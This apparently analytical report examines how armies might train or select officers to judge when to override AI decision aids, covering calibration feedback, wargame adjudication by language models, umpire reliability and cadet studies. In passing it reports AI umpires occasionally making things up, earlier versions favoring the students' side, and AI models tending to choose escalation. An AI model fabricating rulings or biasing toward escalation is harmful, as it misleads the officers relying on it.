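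Exercises have a clear advantage here because an instructor who knows what the vehicle was can tell the officer after every decision, including her overrides. The instructor can also require her to keep judging the outputs of an aid she has stopped trusting. These measures make the exercise somewhat less realistic. In a live field exercise where umpires inspect only the vehicles that officers choose to attack, feedback is as selective as in war. In operations, units could also get some of the missing feedback by checking a random sample of overridden outputs with a second sensor.

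Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In their earlier work, people repeatedly watched a chance process play out, then gave quite accurate answers to probability questions that most people get wrong, and felt confident in those answers.

### Chess players who overrate themselves

Tournament chess meets all five conditions about as well as any human activity. Players learn the result as soon as the game ends, the rules don't change, and every player has a public Elo rating that rises after good results and falls after bad ones. If these conditions were enough to produce calibration, experienced players would know how good they are.

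Most don't. Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for an average of 18.8 years. On average, they put their own ability 89 points above their rating. The standard Elo formula gives the expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, for a player who is *D* points stronger than the opponent:

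expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

An 89-point rating advantage gives an expected score of about 0.63 per game, so in 100 games against opponents with the same rating, these players would expect about 63 points, when their ratings predicted 50. Low-rated players overestimated themselves the most, while the top players were calibrated. About 60 percent of players thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

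Some of the overconfident players might have been right, because a rating lags behind the ability of a player who is improving fast. But a year later, only 11.3 percent of them had reached the rating they claimed. The gap was also large enough to matter. Heck told APS Observer, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that he would not feel good about a match against someone rated 89 points above him.

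Ratings may still have taught the players something. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked chess and poker players to predict how they would do against the rest of the field. Both groups were too optimistic, but the chess players made informed guesses, while the poker players' forecasts were no better than random. Poker depends more on luck, and its players know less about their opponents' ability, so we can't tell from this comparison whether ratings made the difference. If ratings did help, they had nearly the opposite effect to calibration training, which usually corrects people's average confidence without helping them tell cases apart.

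The chess study is strong evidence that results alone don't cure overconfidence. It is weaker evidence against scored calibration training, because a chess rating measures playing skill rather than forecasting accuracy. Chess players don't normally forecast their chance of winning each game and then study a graph comparing their forecasts with their results. An officer who learns only whether each of her overrides was right could likewise become good at catching errors and still overrate herself. So instructors also need to score her stated probabilities and make her work through the record. Sieck and Arkes's feedback had no effect until they made participants work through theirs.

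### How a kind exercise can teach the wrong lesson

An exercise can meet the first four conditions and fail the fifth. In a hypothetical drill on grass, an aid labels every vehicle as a tank, although half are inflatable decoys. Ninety percent of the decoys have no tracks, compared with 10 percent of the tanks. Officers soon learn to override the label when they see no tracks, and they get 90 percent of the cases right. They then deploy to rocky ground, where 90 percent of real tanks leave no visible tracks. If they keep following their rule, they will override 90 percent of the correct "tank" labels.

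The feedback in that drill was sound, and more practice would only have made the officers more confident in the rule. To prevent this, instructors could train officers on images from several kinds of terrain and hold one kind back for the final test. A large drop in scores on the unfamiliar terrain would show that the officers had learned a feature of the exercise instead of a weakness of the aid.

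An exercise can also differ from an operation in how much pressure it puts on officers. Kahneman and Klein note that the US Navy began a research program on tactical decisions under stress after the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. An officer may look for the warning signs she has learned when she has a minute to study each photograph at a quiet desk, but not when she has five seconds and three people are talking on the radio. Instructors can test for this by giving her similar cases in both conditions and comparing how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones.

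Stakes are harder to reproduce in an exercise. An officer may override an aid freely when a mistake loses her ten points, but hesitate when it could get people killed or end her career. Clear rules on how serious each kind of error is would help, but no exercise can fully recreate the fear of those consequences, so good scores in a drill are only partial evidence of how she will act in combat.

Officers may also apply what they have learned too widely. Kahneman and Klein consider it normal for professionals to have "fractionated expertise", meaning that they are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People find it hard to see where their skill ends, which makes them overconfident. An officer with excellent scores at checking an AI aid's vehicle labels might feel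 qualified to overrule the aid's choice of route. Her training record should therefore name the tasks she was tested on, and some test cases should be so unfamiliar that the right response is to ask a specialist.

### Which reliance decisions meet the conditions

An exercise can meet all five conditions when officers make many decisions about facts that their choices don't change. The clearest case is identifying vehicles in photographs. Other examples are checking whether software has copied a map reference correctly from a message, or whether a transcript matches a recording. The aid's errors must also come with cues that officers can see. If officers are no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones after several hundred scored decisions, the cues may be absent or too weak for people to use consistently. Kahneman and Klein point out that statistical methods find and apply weak cues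 better than people do, so software might then be better than officers at flagging outputs to doubt.

Summaries can come close to meeting the conditions if instructors check them against the source documents beforehand to find omitted facts. If each set of documents takes an hour to prepare, 50 sets take more than a working week, but later classes can reuse them.

Decisions about whole plans don't meet the conditions. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as an activity with valid cues but uncertain results, so a better plan improves the odds without guaranteeing success. If the staff's plan succeeds 60 percent of the time and the language model's 40 percent, playing each once gives a 36 percent chance that only the better plan succeeds and a 16 percent chance that only the worse one does. In the remaining 48 percent of cases, both succeed or both fail, and the staff learns nothing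 about which was better. Most exercises play only one plan, so the staff learns even less.

Officers can still practice on parts of a plan that have definite answers, such as whether the fuel will last or whether the draft puts one battalion in two places at once. This would teach them to catch a language model's factual and arithmetic errors, but not when to prefer its plan to their own.

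## Can a wargame supply the right answer for scoring reliance?

An officer can check the fuel figures in an AI aid's draft plan against a table. But to score her decision to accept or override the whole plan, someone has to judge how the plan would have turned out. In a wargame, where opposing players make decisions in a simulated conflict, umpires do this through adjudication. They can rule on any plan within hours, but their rulings aren't meant to serve as ground truth. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that specialists at a Naval War College forum agreed that the goal of adjudication is to give players plausible results to plan from, not to predict real ones.

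### How umpires reach a result

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) traces the main methods of adjudicating wargames back to Kriegsspiel, the Prussian wargame of the 1820s. Its umpires settled each clash with tables and dice, which wargamers call rigid adjudication. By the 1870s many umpires found the rules too slow and relied on their own judgment instead, which is called free adjudication. Wargamers have since added other methods.

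| Method | How umpires settle a clash | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | They apply fixed rules, tables and dice | The rules may be slow or leave something out |
| Free | They use their professional judgment | Results depend on their knowledge and biases |
| Semi-rigid | They start from the rules but may overrule them | They may disagree about when to overrule |
| Computer model | They run a simulation | Players can't see its assumptions |
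| Language model | They ask AI software for a ruling and usually edit it | It may give a different ruling next time |

The Naval War College's Halsey games use semi-rigid tables drawn from real operations, exercises, weapons tests and intelligence. STORM, a computer model of air, land and sea campaigns, can work through 30 days of ground combat in seconds. Course notes on opanalytics.ca point out that such software resembles rigid rules, but players see only a screen. People still sometimes have to step in, and *Improving Virtual / Constructive Training and Experimentation with Human Adjudication* (Yanoschik, 2011) describes umpires overriding simulated engagements that ended unreasonably. According to Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, the adjudication method is often chosen out of necessity.

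### Why players dispute the result

Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication at the Naval War College, told the forum that players are usually unhappy with rulings because they think the umpires don't know what they are doing. Umpires see both sides' moves, but each team learns only what its own headquarters would know, so a reasonable ruling can look absurd to the players. Umpires and players also have to extrapolate from peacetime, and Pellegrino doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers at sea.

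Umpires also work under time pressure. They typically have about two hours to turn a move's orders into results, and sorting the orders can take a third of that. In one large game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move.

Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that umpires are dominant players, not impartial controllers. In one Cold War game that the forum discussed, for example, the players running the Soviet side had drafted a nuclear strike order as a contingency, and the organizers apparently carried it out without asking them. A forum participant objected that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. If an AI aid had predicted that the Soviet side would hold back, an instructor who scored by the game's result would have faulted any officer who accepted the prediction, even though the organizers had made the decision to strike.

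Downes-Martin adds that common adjudication methods become unreliable on novel problems about which there is little experience or data, such as information warfare or a regional nuclear conflict. Commanders may most want an AI aid's help with these problems.

### How much umpires' rulings vary

Epstein, who founded a wargaming consultancy, measured how often AI umpires' rulings change, using 378 actions from nine games about a cyberattack by AI agents. In these games, a player states an action's chance of success and the umpire sets a target number. The action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus any adjustment, reaches the target. Epstein kept the original die rolls and had language models make the rulings again. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. The rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely,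 set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

| Share of results that changed | Model adjusts the rules | Model rules freely |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 rules again on the same actions | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again on the same actions | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini replaces Opus | 7.9% | 17.5% |

Giving the models a rule to start from made them much more consistent. Replacing one model with the other changed results only about 3 percentage points more often than the models' own inconsistency would explain, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

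If every action had one right result, at least one of any two conflicting rulings would be wrong, so a model that gives conflicting rulings 16 percent of the time would be wrong at least 8 percent of the time on average. But consistency does not prove accuracy, since the game's rules always give the same ruling yet set an easier target for players who claim better odds. Epstein had no correct answers or human umpires for comparison, so the experiment cannot show which rulings were best.

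A panel of four models reversed 40 of the results the rules had given, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. An instructor who compared only the overall success rates would think the two methods interchangeable, although one trainee in nine would have received the opposite result from the other method.

### Plans that nobody can mark right or wrong

Pfaff raises a more basic objection than inconsistent umpires, using a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct solution. Identifying an enemy vehicle is a puzzle. Operators may be unsure at the time, but in principle they can find out what the vehicle was and retrain the software if the software was wrong. Predicting what the enemy intends, or choosing a course of action, is a mystery, and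 people may still dispute the answer after the battle. Good plans can fail and bad ones can succeed, so a single result could not show which plan deserved acceptance, even if the umpire always knew what would have happened.

Pfaff would instead judge whether the staff and its software together fit their environment, meaning that they detect and present what matters, offer plausible explanations, and revise those explanations when events don't match. Commanders would check this in every decision cycle and watch for drift. This is a sensible way to run a headquarters, but it doesn't provide a right answer to score against. Two instructors could disagree about whether an explanation was plausible just as easily as about whether a plan would have worked.

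The argument is also weaker for exercises than for war. A real enemy's intentions may stay hidden, but in a wargame the enemy commander is a colleague who can report them. Burns and colleagues suggest using move sheets and surveys to record what players intended. An instructor could have the opposing team write down its main objective before each turn, then score whether officers were right to accept the AI aid's estimate of it. This turns one of Pfaff's mysteries into a puzzle, provided the opposing team has chosen an objective.

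### What an unreliable umpire does to scores

Suppose a trainee makes the right reliance decision with probability *a*, and an umpire correctly identifies the right decision with probability *q*. Their errors are independent. The umpire will mark the trainee right when both are right, and also when both are wrong, because there are only two choices. The trainee's apparent accuracy is therefore

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

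If the umpire is right 75 percent of the time, a trainee with a true accuracy of 80 percent will appear to be 65 percent accurate (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), and one with a true accuracy of 60 percent will appear to be 55 percent accurate. The umpire's errors halve the gap between them, from 20 points to 10.

The last column below shows how many decisions each trainee must make to give an instructor an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

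| Umpire's accuracy | Better trainee appears | Weaker trainee appears | Decisions needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 60% | about 80 |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | about 130 |
| 75% | 65% | 55% | about 370 |
| 60% | 56% | 52% | about 2,400 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Halving the gap would by itself quadruple the number of decisions needed. The increase is slightly larger here because luck affects scores more when they are close to 50 percent. A staff that produces two plans a week would need more than three years to make 370 decisions.

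Unreliable rulings also distort feedback on confidence. Suppose an officer correctly gives certain outputs a 10 percent chance of being wrong. An umpire who is right 75 percent of the time will mark 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 90 = 30 percent of them as wrong. On a calibration graph, the officer will seem to trust the aid too much. If she follows the instructor's advice and raises her estimates, they will match the umpire's rulings more closely but will overstate how often the aid is wrong.

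An instructor who knew the umpire's accuracy could reverse the formula and recover each trainee's true accuracy on average. But that requires some cases with known answers, and it doesn't reduce the number of decisions needed.

### When the umpire shares the aid's errors

The formula assumes that the umpire's errors are independent of the aid's. If both make the same mistakes, the scores can reward the wrong officers. In the next table, an aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. The careful officer catches 15 of the aid's 20 errors but also overrides five right answers.

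| Points out of 100 | True score | Umpire 90% right, with unrelated errors | Umpire 90% right, sharing half of the aid's errors | Umpire 80% right, sharing all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 74 | 90 | 100 |
| Careful officer | 90 | 82 | 85 | 80 |
| Catches every error and overrides nothing else | 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

An umpire who shares half of the aid's errors gives the officer who accepts everything the same score as a perfect officer, and a better score than the careful officer. Scoring more decisions would only make the instructor more confident in this false ranking. The instructor could not detect the fault from the umpire's overall accuracy either, since two of the umpires in the table are equally accurate. The instructor has to test the umpire on cases where the aid is known to be wrong.

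This is a practical concern because language models can now serve as both aid and umpire, and the two may well share errors. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that models without step-by-step reasoning judged games more like one another than like people, although reasoning models came closer to people. Epstein describes a medical question that eight AI systems got wrong in the same way, and an AI auditor sided with them against the original source. The notes to a podcast by Schneider and McSpadden (2026), *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, mention that AI models tend to choose escalation when the stakes are open-ended. If an aid recommends escalation and a similar model decides whether it worked, an officer who rightly objects may lose points.

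### AI in officers' wargames and evaluations

Spahr, Mandle and Stinchfield (2025), in the War Room article *Back to the Basics in Wargaming*, describe a three-day US Army War College game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Students used a language model to help write their plans. Instructors then loaded both sides' plans into a language model, which found where the plans conflicted and recommended an outcome. In this first trial, instructors didn't specify any criteria, and the model chose its own, including how well a plan combined land, sea, air and other forces. Instructors decided the results of major combat themselves, while the model estimated the losses, and they corrected the model when it occasionally made things up.

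The government's own AI software kept freezing, so the groups switched to commercial systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Unless instructors prevent it, the same model could help both write and judge a plan. Students who knew the model's criteria could also tailor their plans to them. Garinet and Murphy (2026), in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education*, warn that officers who get used to an exercise's design may learn to succeed within the scenario instead of against an adaptive opponent.

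The Army's Command and General Staff College ran a similar experiment on November 12, 2025. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that the 32 students first had two hours of instruction in using AI, including when to override it. They completed nine turns, compared with about two a day in a conventional wargame. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by instructors and students who took part, reports that officers repeatedly corrected the AI umpire. They raised the enemy's lethality when the umpire underestimated missile salvos, for instance, and they checked its results against tables of hit probabilities. Earlier versions of the umpire had favored the students' side.

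Those corrections were reliance decisions, and instructors could have scored the ones that the tables settled. But the same AI agent also gave advice. In the sixth turn, it warned the supply planners of a fuel shortage they had missed at a staging base. If the planners had overridden the warning, the same agent would have strongly influenced whether the base ran out of fuel.

In a pilot called MilBench, the US Army War College also gave commercial AI models its oral comprehensive examination, and no faculty member failed any of them. A pass means that the examiners found the answers convincing, but it doesn't show that the strategy would work.

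Wargame results may soon affect promotions. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced a Joint Warfighter Evaluation for colonels and Navy captains seeking promotion (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star*). According to a summary of Davis (2026), *Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions*, the formats the services will use include digital wargames and AI-enabled evaluations. If a service scored a candidate on 20 free rulings by an AI umpire as inconsistent as those Epstein tested, running the umpire again would change about three of the rulings.

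### Better sources of right answers

The most reliable option is to plant factual questions in the scenario. Spahr and colleagues report that instructors kept having to look up how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours and how much ammunition is on Guam. They recommend agreeing on such figures in advance, partly to stop competitive students from "calling foul". A carrier making 30 knots covers 2,160 nautical miles in 72 hours. If an AI aid's plan requires it to cover 3,000 in that time, an officer should override that part of the plan, and scoring the decision doesn't require an umpire's opinion.

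Historical cases also have answers that nobody in the exercise can influence. With the Cold War estimates that Miller scored, for example, officers could judge whether to accept an aid's claim that a country wanted nuclear weapons. Instructors would have to disguise the cases, since officers might recognize them. A language model's training data may also include accounts of them, which would make the model look more accurate than it would be on a new crisis. Each case has only one outcome, so instructors could score predictions over many cases but could not learn how a rejected plan would have done.

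An instructor can estimate each plan's odds of success by running the wargame repeatedly from the same decision point. If one plan succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, about 95 runs of each would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A fast computer model could complete these runs overnight. The instructor could then score officers by which plan had the better odds instead of by the result of a single run.

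But repeating the runs removes luck without correcting the model's mistakes. The Small Wars Journal article counts the nine turns as equivalent to 900 because the group used hundreds of random trials within each turn. If the software underestimates enemy missiles, it will do so in every trial. An instructor should also repeat the runs under different assumptions, such as deadlier missiles or slower resupply. If a reasonable change in the assumptions changes which plan is better, the instructor has no right answer to score against.

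Instructors can ask a panel to answer questions that no table or simulation can settle. In a method that Epstein takes from the wargame designer Tom Mouat, panel members estimate the odds independently and reveal their estimates at the same time. The organizer uses the median and records how far apart the estimates were. Instructors could then score only the cases on which the panel largely agreed and discuss the rest, though this would leave many of the hardest decisions unscored.

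Disagreement within a panel may not identify the doubtful cases, though. When Epstein's four AI models broadly agreed, their ruling differed from the rules' result 9.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent when they were far apart. The models could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Human experts may be better at recognizing hard cases, and instructors can test this by mixing in some cases with known answers. The panel should judge without seeing the aid's recommendation or the game's result, so that it neither repeats the aid's errors nor is swayed by hindsight. Even then, the panel will probably be less accurate on whole plans than on the known cases, because cases with clear answers tend to be easier.

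## Is it better to select people who rely well on AI aids or to train them?

Instructors could also use exercise scores to select officers instead of training them. An army might then put the officers who already know when to override an AI aid in the posts where this skill matters most, and save the cost of training the rest. This makes sense only if officers differ enough in the skill and a test can measure the difference.

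### How military users start out

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study of the general public, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants identified ten aircraft under time pressure. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did 23 percent of the time.

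Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew the least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with some background in AI and 16 percent among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. The lower rate among people with the most background may therefore be a bias shift, meaning that they were less willing to take any advice, good or bad.

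Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice identifications right | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of all rounds with AI advice) | 9.0% | 3.9% |
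| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for background) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice (share of all rounds with AI advice) | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The real difference may be larger, because wrong advice can only mislead people who start with the right answer, and the public probably did so less often.

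The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, is harder to interpret. They conclude that both groups were equally prone to it. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is almost exactly what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice (236 people × 5 rounds × 44 percent = 519). If so, the row includes rounds in which people had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, and the two groups could differ considerably in how often they actually rejected good advice.

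Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the aid was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying more on tested equipment would be sensible in practice, but in this experiment the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to the aid's accuracy.

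Israeli personnel have shown a clearer reluctance to rely on AI. In two experiments reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 of them used a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

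Participants were warier of software than of colleagues. The results don't show which attitude was more appropriate, because that depends on how often each source is correct. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. In Australian simulations of decisions about whether to shoot, some people may have ignored the AI. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* concludes that researchers should not assume users always take an AI system's data into account.

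Together, these studies give little support to the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But the studies tested people who were new to the aid. An officer who has seen the same software get hundreds of cases right may check it much less carefully.

### Were the cadets selected or trained?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presented the cadets' results as evidence for training. West Point does teach all its cadets about AI, but it also selects them through competitive admissions. Nobody tested these cadets before their training began, so they might have done just as well before it.

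The two groups differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used AI. The public sample came from nine countries and was 57 percent female, compared with 28 percent of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

The gap remained after adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, and none of these factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. If lessons about AI explained the cadets' advantage, people who knew more about AI should have made fewer of these errors. This is only weak evidence against training as the explanation, though, because the study measured knowledge crudely, with two quiz questions and a few items about experience. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove what caused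 the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

West Point could settle the question by testing each new class on arrival, training a randomly chosen half to use AI aids, and then retesting everyone. The arrival scores would show how much of the advantage cadets already had, and the difference between the two halves' scores on the second test would show how much the training added.

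### How forecasters were selected

The Good Judgment Project had a much better basis for selection. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that the project ranked thousands of forecasters after seasons that lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions each. The project named the top 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them in teams together.

*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the top forecasters remained highly accurate year after year. If their success had been luck, most would have fallen back to the average the next year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70 percent kept their status from one year to the next, with some decline towards the average, whereas luck alone would have kept only about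 2 percent of them at the top.

The superforecasters also gained excellent teammates, so individual skill does not explain all of this persistence. Like West Point, the project selected people and then treated them differently, so their later scores reflect both the selection and the treatment.

Selection still seems to have produced the largest differences. The best superforecaster in the second year had a Brier score of 0.14 on the original scale from 0 to 2, more than 60 percent better than the control group. This score overstates the typical benefit of selection, since the best of thousands of forecasters will have been lucky as well as skilled. In the results that Moore and colleagues analyzed, working in a team raised the share of correct forecasts by about two percentage points, and an hour of training raised it by less than one. AI Impacts ranks past performance first among the factors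 associated with good forecasting, teamwork fourth and the training seventh.

However, the project could be much more selective than most armies. It needed only a few dozen excellent forecasters and could leave the other 98 percent out of its elite teams. A brigade that gives an AI aid to everyone on its staff must work with the officers it already has.

### Who is likely to rely well on an aid?

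A nine-month tournament is too slow for most personnel decisions, so a shorter test or questionnaire would be useful. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five groups, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Type of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Brier scores on earlier questions |
| Agreement with others | How close a person's forecasts are to the group's average |
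| Behavior | How often a person updates a forecast |
| Thinking style and ability | Tests of reasoning or open-mindedness |
| Expertise | Education, job history and knowledge of the subject |

If reliance works the same way, an officer's rank or years of service would be a poor guide to how well they rely on AI aids. Agreement with colleagues could help with selection where nobody knows the right answers, although it would favor officers who share their colleagues' mistakes.

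Actively open-minded thinking means looking for evidence against one's own view and taking it seriously. Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters tended to think this way. In the experiments by Martin and Mandel, people who thought this way tended to be well calibrated but did not improve more than others. Testing for it might therefore help an army choose people who are already well calibrated, but not those who will benefit most from a course. Neither study tested whether open-minded people also handle an AI's advice better, though one might expect it.

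Skill at the task is a better-established predictor of success with an aid. Berger and colleagues divided people in five datasets into high, middle and low performers by their accuracy without AI. The high performers were also the most accurate with AI advice, but they were not consistently better at telling right advice from wrong or at adjusting how much advice they took. A test of unaided skill would therefore identify officers who reach more right answers, but not necessarily those who best judge when and how much to rely on an aid.

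Knowing one's own accuracy also seems to help. Caplin and colleagues found that better-calibrated people gained more from an AI's estimates. Experience with AI is less useful for selecting people. It changed how much advice people took in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, but did not predict errors in the comparison with the cadets.

Some traits may affect how people respond to an aid without improving their decisions. A reader who summarised the Israeli results in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. An army that selected officers for their willingness to accept AI recommendations could therefore end up with more vengeful officers.

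The best selection test is therefore probably a sample of the work, in which officers make scored decisions with the aid they will use.

### Does the skill carry over to other aids?

A test taken with one aid is useful for later postings only if the people who do well on it also do well with other aids. Superforecasters stayed accurate across a wide range of topics, but their task was always to give probabilities for world events. AI Impacts claims only that past performance is a predictor within "the same broad domain".

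There seems to be no comparable study of reliance, and there are reasons to doubt that relying well on aids is a general skill. The Canadian analysts whom Kelly and Mandel tested were overconfident on one task and underconfident on another. Students who had learned to notice when an aid missed a fault still accepted its wrong diagnoses. An officer may catch false tank labels because she knows what tanks look like, but that knowledge would not help her notice a gap in a summary of supply reports.

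An army could find out whether one selection test would work for every aid by giving a few hundred officers three tests, two with the same aid and one with a different aid for a different task. The correlation between scores on the two same-aid tests would show how reliable the test is. If scores on the third test correlated much less with those two than those two did with each other, the army would need a separate selection test for each aid.

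### How much could selection gain?

Even a perfectly relevant test will choose some people who were merely lucky. Suppose officers make the right reliance decision 70 percent of the time on average. Their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 65 and 75 percent. In a test of 100 decisions, luck typically shifts a score by √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 points. The test's reliability, the measure used earlier for airport screeners, is then

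5² ÷ (5² + 4.6²) = 0.54

If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain from selection is

gain = *i* × *s* × √*r*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of true skill, *r* is the reliability, and *i* is how many standard deviations above average the chosen people score. For the top fifth, *i* is 1.40, so the gain is 1.40 × 5 × √0.54, or about 5.2 points. The chosen officers will have scored about 79.5 percent on the test but will average only about 75 percent afterwards. Anyone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the officers had become careless.

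The next table shows the gain in percentage points for tests of different lengths.

| Decisions in the test | Reliability | Choosing the top 20% | Choosing the top 50% | Choosing the top 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.23 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Suppose a course raises every officer's rate by 3 points. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, since Mozannar and colleagues' lessons on an AI's weaknesses improved accuracy by about 5 percent on one task and not at all on another. Training would beat selection if the army needed most of its officers to use the aid. If officers were selected with a test of 100 decisions, the two would be about equal when the army needed half of its officers, and selection would be better when it needed only a fifth. The army could also select the top fifth and then train them, which would gain about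 8 points if the best officers benefit from the course as much as everyone else.

The gain from selection depends heavily on how much officers differ in true skill. If the standard deviation of true skill were 2.5 points instead of 5, choosing the top fifth with 100 decisions would gain only 1.7 points instead of 5.2, because the differences would be smaller and harder to measure. Berger and colleagues found that high and low performers judged advice about equally well, which suggests that the differences may be small. The gain also shrinks if the test uses a different aid from the job. If skill with the two aids has a correlation of 0.5, the 5.2-point gain falls to 2.6.

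A test that affects careers should also be longer than one that only guides training. In this example, it would take about 336 decisions to reach a reliability of 0.8, the level recommended for airport screeners when their scores affect their jobs. These decisions also serve as practice if officers get feedback on them. A unit could therefore train everyone and use the scores to choose people for the few posts where errors are most serious.

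### Leaving the reliance decision to a rule

An organization could also avoid the problem by not asking anyone to accept or override the aid. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each answer a question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if not, a second person who has also answered independently breaks the tie.

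They simulated this rule with people's unaided answers from ten datasets and compared it with people who received the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall. It did better because people who receive advice tend to keep their own answers. When the AI was right, an independent tiebreaker sided with it in 71 percent of disagreements, compared with 34 percent for people who saw its advice. When the AI was wrong, the rule did worse, because tiebreakers rejected its answer in only 47 percent of disagreements, compared with 80 percent for people receiving advice. But the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so the rule's gains outweighed its losses.

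If the officer is right 70 percent of the time, her aid is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, both are right in 56 cases out of 100, she alone in 14 and the aid alone in 24. If she responds to the aid's advice as people did on average in the ten datasets, her final answers will be right in 56 + 0.80 × 14 + 0.34 × 24 cases, or about 75. Under the rule, they will be right in 56 + 0.47 × 14 + 0.71 × 24 cases, or about 80.

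| Method | Right answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 70 |
| Officer who sees the aid's advice | 75 |
| Always accepting the aid's answer | 80 |
| Rule, with tiebreakers as in the datasets | 80 |
| Rule, if everyone's errors were unrelated | 83 |

The rule beats the officer with advice but only matches the aid on its own. It would do better if the second officer's errors were independent of the first officer's and the aid's, but people and AI systems often find the same cases difficult. The rule also depends on people having some skill at the task. In the dataset of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 percent of the time, some groups who saw the AI's advice with explanations did better than the rule.

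Selection can still help in choosing the tiebreaker. The tiebreaker sees only the disputed cases, which were 22 to 49 percent of the total depending on the dataset, so a unit could give the job to its few best officers. Berger and colleagues found that low performers gained most from a strong tiebreaker. The unit could select for ordinary skill at the task, which is easier to measure than skill at judging advice.

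### Why commanders might refuse

Commanders may object that a rule takes away a decision that belongs to them. An article in the legal journal Justice explains that in the Israeli military only a commander can make the final decision to use force, and that AI tools don't change this. The objection is weaker if the rule only identifies a vehicle and the commander still decides whether to attack it, but stronger if the identification leaves the commander no practical choice.

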